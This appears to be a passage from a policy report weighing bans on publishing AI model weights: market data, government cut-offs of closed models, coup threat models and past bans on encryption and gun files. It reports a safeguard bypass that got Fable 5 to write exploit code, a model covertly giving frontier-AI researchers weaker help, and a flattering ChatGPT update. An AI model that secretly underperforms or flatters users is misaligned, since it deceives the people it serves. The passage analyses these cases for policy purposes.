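But small models do not yet meet every need. In *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters at the university hospital in Lausanne, Switzerland. The best almost always found a fact the researchers had planted in a long medical letter. None was consistently satisfactory on harder tasks, such as summarising letters and supporting clinical decisions. In finding names and other identifying details in patient records, the best scored 0.34 out of 1, while an older kind of language model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94.

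These results do not show that Lausanne needs the largest open models. The researchers gave the six models no extra training or search tools, which might have improved their scores, and the hospital's hardware could not easily have run much larger models. A ban on publishing very large models would affect such a hospital little at first. The hospital might still have new models to choose from later, since developers could distil their large private models into small ones and publish those. A ban defined by capability would restrict the hospital more if it covered small models once they became good enough for the difficult tasks.

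Banning models by country of origin is a poor way to target only frontier models, because it covers small models too. Dunivin estimates that in 2026, about 9% of papers that used a single model family and had no visible link to China used a Chinese open-weight family. Alibaba's Qwen also appears in national projects in countries including Egypt, Thailand and Uganda.

The reply that a ban could spare less capable models is weakest for cyber defence. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used, was among the best open models at hacking at the time, so a ban on the most capable ones could easily have covered it. Hugging Face did not report whether a smaller model would have been enough, but a model's knowledge of attacks helps both investigators and intruders.

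Safety research on the newest models has a similar problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that open models are easier to study. If a ban increased their lag behind closed models from months to years, independent researchers could still examine older models, but these might lack the abilities that prompted the ban. To study newer models, they would need permission from the companies whose safety claims they wanted to check.

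## Market data on whether open weights limit the power of closed providers

A business that can no longer download new models can usually buy access to a closed one. Critics of a class-wide ban expect the price of that access to rise once the open alternatives are gone. Nobody has observed a market before and after such a ban, but economists have studied what customers choose and pay now, mostly with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of open and closed models through one account.

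### Many sellers for one model

When a developer publishes weights under a permissive licence, any company with suitable hardware can sell access to the model. These companies offer nearly the same product, so one that charges far more than its costs risks losing customers. This pushes the price towards the cost of running the model, mainly chips and electricity. Only the developer and its licensed partners can sell access to a closed model.

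Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found 16 hosts selling DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Extra sellers make little difference if the developer sets the price. All five services that offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 charged the same price.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of hosts grew from 27 in early 2025 to 90 by the end of the year. It also estimates that a host that raised its price for a model by 10% would lose only slightly more than 10% of its business in the short run. If customers saw the hosts as interchangeable, that host would lose nearly all of its business. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, so they can probably charge somewhat above cost.

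Nagle and Yue tested the mechanism and found that open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was a modest −0.23, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Even that correlation may have other causes, such as the size of the models that hosts prefer to run.

### Prices and choices in 2025

Providers charge by the token, a word fragment that a model reads or writes. Nagle and Yue found that in the summer of 2025, customers on OpenRouter paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. The open models scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on a test of graduate-level science questions. The average time an open model took to match the best closed model's score on that test fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

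Demirer and colleagues compared models with equal benchmark scores and found the open ones about 90% cheaper. Part of that gap is the profit closed developers make from having no rival sellers. The rest arises at least partly because closed developers have to recover training costs from their customers, whereas independent hosts of open models did not pay for the training.

Despite costing more, closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue in Nagle and Yue's data. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and programming at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. After adjusting for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that open models got 63% to 88% less use than closed ones.

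They could not determine why. Customers might distrust unfamiliar or foreign developers, find switching expensive, or value qualities that the tests do not measure. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models still gave more than 90% of their work to one of them. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, it drew customers mainly from older Sonnet models. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, argues in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) that customers buy a whole service, which includes things a file of weights does not provide, such as software tools, support and a company they can hold liable.

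These findings count against the claim that open models limit the power of closed developers. Sellers of closed models have little reason to cut prices if customers stay with them even when a better and cheaper open model is available. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, similarly concludes that closed providers keep their pricing power for critical work, while open models are used for high-volume, lower-value work.

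However, a closed developer might lower its prices to keep the customers most likely to leave. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, models a market in which users with simple needs take the cheap open alternative and the most demanding users stay with the premium product. The closed seller then does best by cutting prices for those in between. Nagle and Yue also think that open models probably restrain closed prices, but they did not measure the size of the effect, which is the most important figure missing from this debate.

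### The shift in 2026

OpenRouter's customers have since moved a large share of their work away from the leading closed models. Taboga's estimates cover the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All use (trillion tokens) | Four companies' closed models (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
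| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Almost all of the change came in the first half of 2026. Use of the four companies' closed models nearly tripled in those six months, while all other use, which includes some closed models from smaller companies, grew about fifteenfold. Open-weight models had 69% of the tokens in a 2026 snapshot by the investor Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*.

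If the average prices of summer 2025 still applied, closed models would collect about 71% of spending with 23% of the tokens. That would be a large fall from 96%, but still most of the revenue. The true figure could be higher or lower, because prices have changed and some newer open models cost much more than the old average.

Kimi K3 is one of the expensive ones. Taboga compares its launch prices with those of other models, and with what it cost to put each through the same set of tests:

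| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open, after a delay | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 |

Moonshot announced these prices on July 16, eleven days before the promised release of the weights. No independent host could undercut it yet, so K3's launch price shows what an open developer charges while it is still the only seller.

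Grok 4.5, a closed model from xAI, was the cheapest to test. Closed developers can therefore compete on price, and customers would still have some cheap models if no open ones were available. The data do not show whether xAI would charge so little without open rivals such as GLM-5.2.

List prices at the top of the market also show no clear trend. In January 2025, output from OpenAI's o1-preview cost $60 per million tokens, twice the price of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Output from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $15 in January 2025, less than a third of the price of Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. The newer models can do much more, so these comparisons are a poor measure of pricing power.

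All of this evidence comes from an unusual group of customers. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles about 1% or less of the market for access to models through a programming interface. Its users chose a service that makes switching between models easy, so they probably try open models more readily than most businesses do. But OpenRouter's data leave out open models that companies run on their own machines. They also leave out large companies' direct contracts with closed developers, and chatbot subscriptions.

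### What customers could save and what they could lose

Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers could save by switching from closed models to open ones. For each week from June to August 2025, they identified closed models that had an open rival with a higher test score and a lower price, then calculated what customers would have paid if they had moved all their work from those models to the open rivals. Average prices would have fallen by about 70%. Scaling this result up from OpenRouter to a world market of $35.1 billion, they estimate a saving of $24.8 billion for 2025, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion under other assumptions about the size of the market and the choice of replacement.

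The calculation uses test scores as the only measure of quality and leaves out the cost of switching. Some of the "saving" is therefore the value customers place on things the tests don't measure. The saving is also a poor estimate of what a ban would cost, because customers were not making it.

Nagle and Yue also made a calculation closer to the effect of a ban. They supposed that open models did not exist and that their users moved to the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well. Total spending would have risen by only 1.0% to 3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. The increase is small because open models had a small share of use at the time and because closed developers also sold cheap models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite.

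The same exercise today would probably give a higher figure, since open models now handle far more of the work. The exercise also assumes that closed developers' prices would stay the same, although critics of a ban expect them to rise. If the loss of open competition let closed developers charge 10% more, then with 96% of a $35.1 billion market they would collect about $3.4 billion more, assuming customers bought the same amount. That is nearly three times the upper estimate of the direct cost. If closed prices did not change, customers would lose only the direct cost. The argument about prices therefore depends mainly on how much closed developers would raise them, which nobody has measured.

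### American companies that use Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published the results of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They examined, among other things, whether American policy left businesses to choose between expensive US models and cheap Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

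The investigators examined three companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a model from Moonshot. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had used 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operations for each.

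Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures can miss much of the use of open models. Customers may also not know that a product uses one. Moonshot's part in Composer 2 became public only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. The chairs tried to measure adoption by downloads instead. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports their finding that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the previous year's downloads on the leading download site. But download counts don't measure use, since a company may download a model fifty times and never use it, or download it once and serve millions of people.

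The chairs warn that American businesses are becoming dependent, as rural telephone companies once did on cheap equipment from China's Huawei. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. More reassuringly, DoorDash said it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Other companies in the same position could also adapt to a ban quickly if a suitable, affordable replacement were available.

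Such a replacement might be hard to find among American open models. The best one came tenth in the ranking that the chairs consulted, behind six Chinese models. A ban on using Chinese weights would therefore push many law-abiding American firms towards a weaker open model or a closed one, even though American developers could still publish their weights.

The chairs made 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

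- a national effort to build American open-weight models
- a standard for tracing where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that tells buyers which models a product contains
- a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure
- systematic testing of Chinese models

The bar would also cover the federal government's own systems, with a narrow waiver process. None of these measures would forbid publication or stop ordinary companies from using Chinese models for private business. In effect, the chairs want to replace Chinese open models with American ones. That recommendation makes little sense unless they think closed models alone cannot meet the demand.

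The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has since urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that businesses in many industries benefit from lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The group has a direct interest in the outcome because software companies would pay more without cheap models.

### A worked example of concentration

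Competition authorities often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) to measure how concentrated a market is. They square each firm's percentage share and add the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among a hundred firms scores 100. The US government's 2023 merger guidelines described a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Imagine a market in which three closed developers hold 35%, 25% and 20% of use, and four open developers hold 5% each. The index is

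35² + 25² + 20² + 4 × 5² = 2,350

If a ban drives out all four open developers and their customers move to the closed companies in proportion to existing shares, the closed companies will hold 43.75%, 31.25% and 25% of the market, and the index will rise to about 3,516. If the customers all choose the largest company, the index will rise to 4,050.

Now suppose the four developers stay in business but sell only hosted access to their models. The index stays at 2,350, but each developer becomes the only seller of its own model. Independent hosts can no longer undercut it, and customers can no longer run the model themselves. A regulator who looked only at the index would miss the effect on prices.

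The result also depends on whether the shares measure tokens or revenue. If the original shares are shares of tokens, and closed models cost eight times as much per token, roughly the ratio Nagle and Yue found, the three closed companies collect about 97% of the revenue, and the index calculated from revenue is already about 3,308. If the open developers leave, it rises by only about 208 points, compared with 1,166 when the shares are counted in tokens. Critics of a ban can therefore cite the token figure, and its defenders the revenue figure, while agreeing on the facts.

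Both scenarios assume that the ban covers all four open developers. If all four were Chinese and the ban covered only American publishers, the shares would not change.

### What investors seem to expect

Financial markets offer indirect evidence, since investors lose money if they misjudge who will profit from AI. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined US government bond yields, the return investors receive for lending, around 47 model releases between late 2022 and August 2025 (23 open and 24 closed). He measured the change in yields from 15 working days before each release to 15 working days after, and compared it with the general trend. He estimated the two groups together because many of these periods overlapped.

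Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. The difference of 0.27 to 0.30 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. It did not seem to depend on how capable the models were, how far they trailed the best model, or whether the open ones came from China.

Investors may therefore expect open and closed AI to affect the economy differently, but it is unclear from this result how. Yields might rise because investors expect faster growth, expect more firms to borrow to build their own systems, or see a greater risk of catastrophe. Björkegren stresses that the sample is small and that other news might have coincided with the releases. In some tests, he could not clearly separate the rise around open releases from the general trend. He also looked at the shares of large American technology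 companies, which would be better evidence about competition. These shares may have done worse around open releases in 2023 and 2024, but the data were too noisy to tell.

Share prices moved more sharply when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Over the following days, Taboga reports, shares in the Chinese open-model developers Z.ai and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by 6.5%, and traded contracts linked to the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5.0% and 1.8%. This pattern suggests that investors saw K3 mainly as a threat to other open developers, which have less to sell besides their models. But company earnings reports, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran came in the same days, so Taboga does not treat the losses as effects of the release.

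### Computing power and the limits of openness

Published weights may do little to spread power if a few companies control everything else needed to use them. David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued this in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They wrote that open models can offer transparency and let others reuse and extend them, but do not by themselves create real competition. Large companies would still control most of the computing power, data, skilled labour and software frameworks needed to build AI and run it at scale. They also argued that these companies use the language of openness to resist regulation and strengthen their position.

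Some later developments count against the strongest version of this view. The number of companies and groups offering their own models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, and most of the newcomers specialised in open models. The growth in hosts also shows that companies can now sell access to a good model without having the means to train one.

The owners of chips and data centres could profit from open models. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of announcing Kimi K3, because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Taboga compares open models with the free software of the 1990s, which made computing cheaper and so increased demand for whatever was still scarce. Microsoft first fought the free Linux operating system but later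 earned money by running it for customers in its data centres.

Competition among hosts pushes prices towards running costs, but those costs include whatever profit the chip maker can charge. The chip maker would keep that power with or without a ban. But control of computing power doesn't fully explain prices, because hosts also buy or rent expensive chips and still sell open models for far less than closed models with similar scores. Restrictions on who may sell a model probably explain at least part of that difference.

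Some of the competition that a ban would end could disappear even without one. Open developers can stop publishing, as OpenAI did with its main models after GPT-2. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs to a developer. Companies that publish their weights must therefore expect a longer-term advantage, and they may stop if it doesn't appear. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes the low prices of leading Chinese developers partly to state support, which lets them sustain heavy losses. It adds that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If such a term applied to hosts, the developer would regain some of the control over prices that it normally gives up by publishing.

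If Chinese developers continue to publish, they may become dominant. A US congressional advisory body has warned that China's open models give it a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage," according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. In this account, wide use of the models across Chinese industry produces data that improve the next versions. But a developer that dominates through open models has less control than a closed company. DeepSeek cannot raise the price of V3 at 16 independent hosts or take the model away from Airbnb's engineers. It can keep its next model private, and customers who relied on regular free improvements would then have to pay its price or find another supplier.

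## Cases of companies and governments controlling access to closed models

A closed developer can withdraw even its current models from customers, and a government can order it to do so. The clearest example is the US Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic, which led the company to switch off two models worldwide.

### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it, for defensive work.

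Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic and the administration dispute how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports David Sacks' account that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic called the finding minor. In its later tests, every model it tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

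The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a licence for any foreign person to use either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

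American customers lost access too. Legion, a US company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the government on June 23. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential," according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion was describing its own harm as a litigant, and it could still use older Claude models and other companies' models. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* notes that the order, which was meant to improve security, also reportedly cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the two models.

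On June 26, the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and users regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company had also promised to give the government early access to some future models and computing power for research, and to warn it promptly about serious ways around its safeguards.

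### An uncertain legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. It had often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers. This one relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to every foreign person worldwide. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for such a broad scope.

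The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user of a hosted model sees only its answers, not its weights or code.

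The legal case for controlling weights is stronger than the case for controlling access to hosted models, because anyone who receives weights has the technology itself. But the export rules exempt software that is already widely available, so the government's legal authority over weights is clearest before they are published. In practice, it has the most power over hosted models.

The order came after months of conflict between Anthropic and the administration. In February, after negotiations over military use of Claude failed, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk." Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a more charitable reading, that officials had a safety concern and export control was the only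 tool immediately available. The public record does not show which reading is right.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 while the administration worked out how to test new models. That request makes it less likely that hostility to Anthropic was the whole explanation. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

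OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it gave the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to release the model in stages but had not expected officials to approve each customer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and others. The administration then cleared a broad launch, which took place on July 9.

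No published order required any of this. The president's executive order of June 2 had said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic served as an implicit threat, so OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration, and OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate. Still, OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its two best models and would have found the request hard to refuse.

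### Companies' own restrictions

Companies also restrict access without government involvement. OpenAI began blocking API access from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies, wherever they operated, from using its services if they were more than half owned by firms from China or other countries it doesn't serve.

Some restrictions target competitors. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms contain a similar ban. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a programming tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. In August, Anthropic ended OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using Anthropic's coding tools. It still allowed OpenAI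 to use Claude for safety tests and comparisons.

Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 disclosed that the model would recognise requests for help with developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, but did not remove it (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Secrecy makes such a limit worse because researchers who don't know they are getting weaker help may conclude that their idea was bad, when they could have tried another model if they had seen a refusal.

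A developer could train an open-weight model to hold back in the same way. But outsiders could test an unchanging copy for as long as they liked, and retrain it if they found the problem.

Most of these cut-offs did limited damage because the customers had alternatives. OpenAI has its own models, and Windsurf offered its users models from other companies. Small developers who want to build a competing model have the most to lose from a ban on publishing weights. The large closed providers' terms forbid using their outputs to train such a model. Without new published weights, these developers would have to start from old ones or train a model from scratch.

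### From exclusive access to political power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that control over very capable AI could let a small group take over a country. Someone who seizes power normally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, so enough refusals can stop a coup. If AI systems could do this work, the plotters would need far fewer people. Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers:

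- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people trust and use widely.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy.

The third danger is the most directly relevant to open weights. If a company automates its own AI research and rapidly improves its models, its leaders, or officials who control the company, could use the improved models before anyone else has anything similar. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a company could also gain political power more slowly, without anyone plotting it, if a government came to rely on the company's private systems for critical strategic work.

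Open models slightly behind the best closed ones would help against some abuses. Journalists or an opposition party could still run a downloaded model if a government ordered every hosting provider to refuse them service. Independent security teams could use open models to find weaknesses before a better-equipped group exploited them.

But even a short delay may mean a large difference in ability. Suppose the best open model stays six months behind the leading model. If the amount of research that the best AI can do doubles every six months, the leading model can do twice as much as the open one. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month, the same delay means six doublings, and the leading model can do 64 times as much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more generally that when the growth rate keeps rising, a small initial lead becomes proportionally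 larger. The real lead could also be longer than public tests suggest. AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking covered only models that companies had released, and a company may have better ones in-house.

Weights do not provide chips, weapons or troops either. A group with a large data centre could run many more copies of a model than its opponents could, and a downloaded model would not stop an automated army that obeyed one person. Published weights could even help people plotting a coup. Davidson and colleagues recommend, among other protections, making AI systems refuse to assist with coups, but users can remove such refusals from an open-weight model.

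*Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that open models are unlikely to do much against concentrated power, because Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. This comparison is better evidence about market power than about political power. Free operating systems still let people run a computer without any company's permission, and open weights offer similar independence in everyday use. But open weights would protect people much less against a group whose private models were improving very quickly.

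### Using the same control to stop harm

Control over access lets a developer cut off criminals as well as legitimate customers. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used Claude against about thirty organisations, and it attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them and warned affected organisations. It could have done neither if the hackers had been running a downloaded model.

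Developers of closed models can also correct faults. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days, after users found that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. Anthropic's response to Amazon's finding is another example, though Anthropic's own account suggests that the fault was small. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

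This kind of control reduces users' privacy. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around Fable 5's safeguards. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 can trigger a review of several conversations from the same account. The companies need this information to catch patterns of misuse, but a government could also demand it from them.

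*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. The June order did badly by that standard. The department had set no public threshold for Anthropic to check its model against, and the letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it four days later. Legion took the matter to court, but by then the models had been off for eleven days, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

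Legislators could correct much of this. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process for restricting models. The Center for American Progress proposes that any restriction require disclosure, be open to challenge in court and perhaps be subject to a congressional override. It warns of a president secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set by Congress. Independent testing would help too, since much of the June dispute was about what Fable 5 could do once someone got around its safeguards. Government testers at CAISI later examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extremely strong.

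Such laws would work well against a hasty official or a company that favours its friends, but less well against a government that ignored its courts, the case that worries Davidson and colleagues. Under such a government, anyone with the right hardware could still run weights they had downloaded.

### Whether a ban would make such control more common

American developers were free to publish weights throughout these events, so this kind of control does not require a ban. The control comes from hosting a model that customers cannot easily replace. The existence of open-weight models also did not prevent the order of June 12.

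Open models may still have made the order more harmful. Rozenshtein wrote that the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long shutdown could damage confidence in the American AI industry. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model that anyone could use, regardless of borders. Z.ai could not have trained the model in a day, so the order can have affected only the timing and advertising of the release. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, warns that strict controls push buyers towards foreign alternatives, even inferior ones.

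There is no evidence that fear of losing customers to open models shortened the June shutdown. Anthropic's new filter and its promises to the government may explain the shutdown's length equally well. If the risk of losing customers does restrain officials and companies, a ban that removed open models would weaken that restraint. A ban on American publishers alone would weaken it less, because GLM-5.2 and its successors would remain available to anyone who could legally use them.

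We cannot tell from these cases how much more often governments or companies would cut off access under a ban. The cases come mostly from two companies and one administration, and there is no similar country with a ban to compare against. Even a simple count would be unreliable, because "is informed" letters are normally secret. This one became public because Anthropic had to explain why its models had disappeared.

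## What earlier bans on publishing digital files show about evasion

Critics also expect people to evade a ban on publishing weights by copying them in secret or getting them from abroad. Governments have tried before to stop digital files from spreading. The United States restricted exports of encryption software in the 1990s and ordered a company to take down designs for a 3D-printed gun in 2013. Many countries have shut or blocked websites that offer pirated films. Researchers have measured the effects of enforcement only for piracy. The encryption and gun cases show whether people obeyed, but not what would have happened without the rule.

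### Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s, Americans could use any encryption at home but generally needed a licence to send strong encryption abroad, because officials wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Denning and Baugh (1999) explain in *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls* that releasing technology to a foreign national in the United States also counted as an export.

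In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had broken US export rules, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then people around the world were using PGP, and convicting Zimmermann would not have removed their copies.

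Software companies mostly obeyed, since they had offices and export revenue to lose, and sold products with weaker encryption abroad. For much of the 1990s, the foreign editions of American web browsers used keys of only 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible key, so a 128-bit key, used by the Swiss cipher IDEA, takes 2^72 times as much work as the 56-bit key of DES, then the American government's standard.

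American export rules gave foreign competitors an opportunity. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) quotes a government advisory group's account of Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. In about four years, Brokat went from almost nothing to half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the American rules also helped it sell a lot of other software.

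In May 1999, Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption, and foreign products were on average about as good as American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that wanted looser export controls, paid for part of the count. The count shows that foreign buyers had substitutes, but it is weaker evidence that the controls created them, because internet use was growing fast and would have raised demand for encryption under any rule. It also does not show how many people used each product. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency had found that American software still dominated world markets.

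The controls therefore did little to stop determined foreigners from getting strong encryption, but foreign customers who didn't try to evade them and relied on whatever came with their browser got weak protection. According to the 1996 study, the rules may also have discouraged American companies from improving the security of ordinary software. This may have helped intelligence agencies, since weak defaults make ordinary messages easier to read, but there is no public measure of how much. Some of the weakness outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still make many browsers and websites use the old export-grade encryption.

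Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued to challenge the controls. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it, and a panel of appeals judges agreed in May 1999. The appeals court withdrew that decision so that more of its judges could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before they did, so the best-known ruling that code is speech never became binding precedent.

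A Senate committee approved a bill on encryption exports in 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, but the bill went no further. The administration announced simpler rules that September and published them in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes a system in which the government reviewed products before sale and companies reported exports afterwards. Officials kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern."

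George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says the 1999 count arguably contributed to the change. In his CSIS column, Reinsch, who ran US export controls at the time, cites encryption as one example of strict controls encouraging foreign alternatives. But the lawsuits and the industry's lobbying also pushed for the change, so it is unclear how much of it was due to evasion and foreign competition.

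### Designs for 3D-printed guns

On May 5, 2013, Defense Distributed, a company run by the law student Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. Three days later, the State Department demanded that the company take the files down, and Wilson complied. *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited* explains that the department treated the files as technical data about weapons, which fall under arms-export law.

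People had already downloaded the gun files more than 100,000 times in two days. Copies were also on the Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site that refused to remove them, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *3-D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet*. The International Business Times noted that re-posting made it impossible to know how far the files had spread. The download figure is weak evidence of harm, because it doesn't show how many people printed the gun or used it in a crime.

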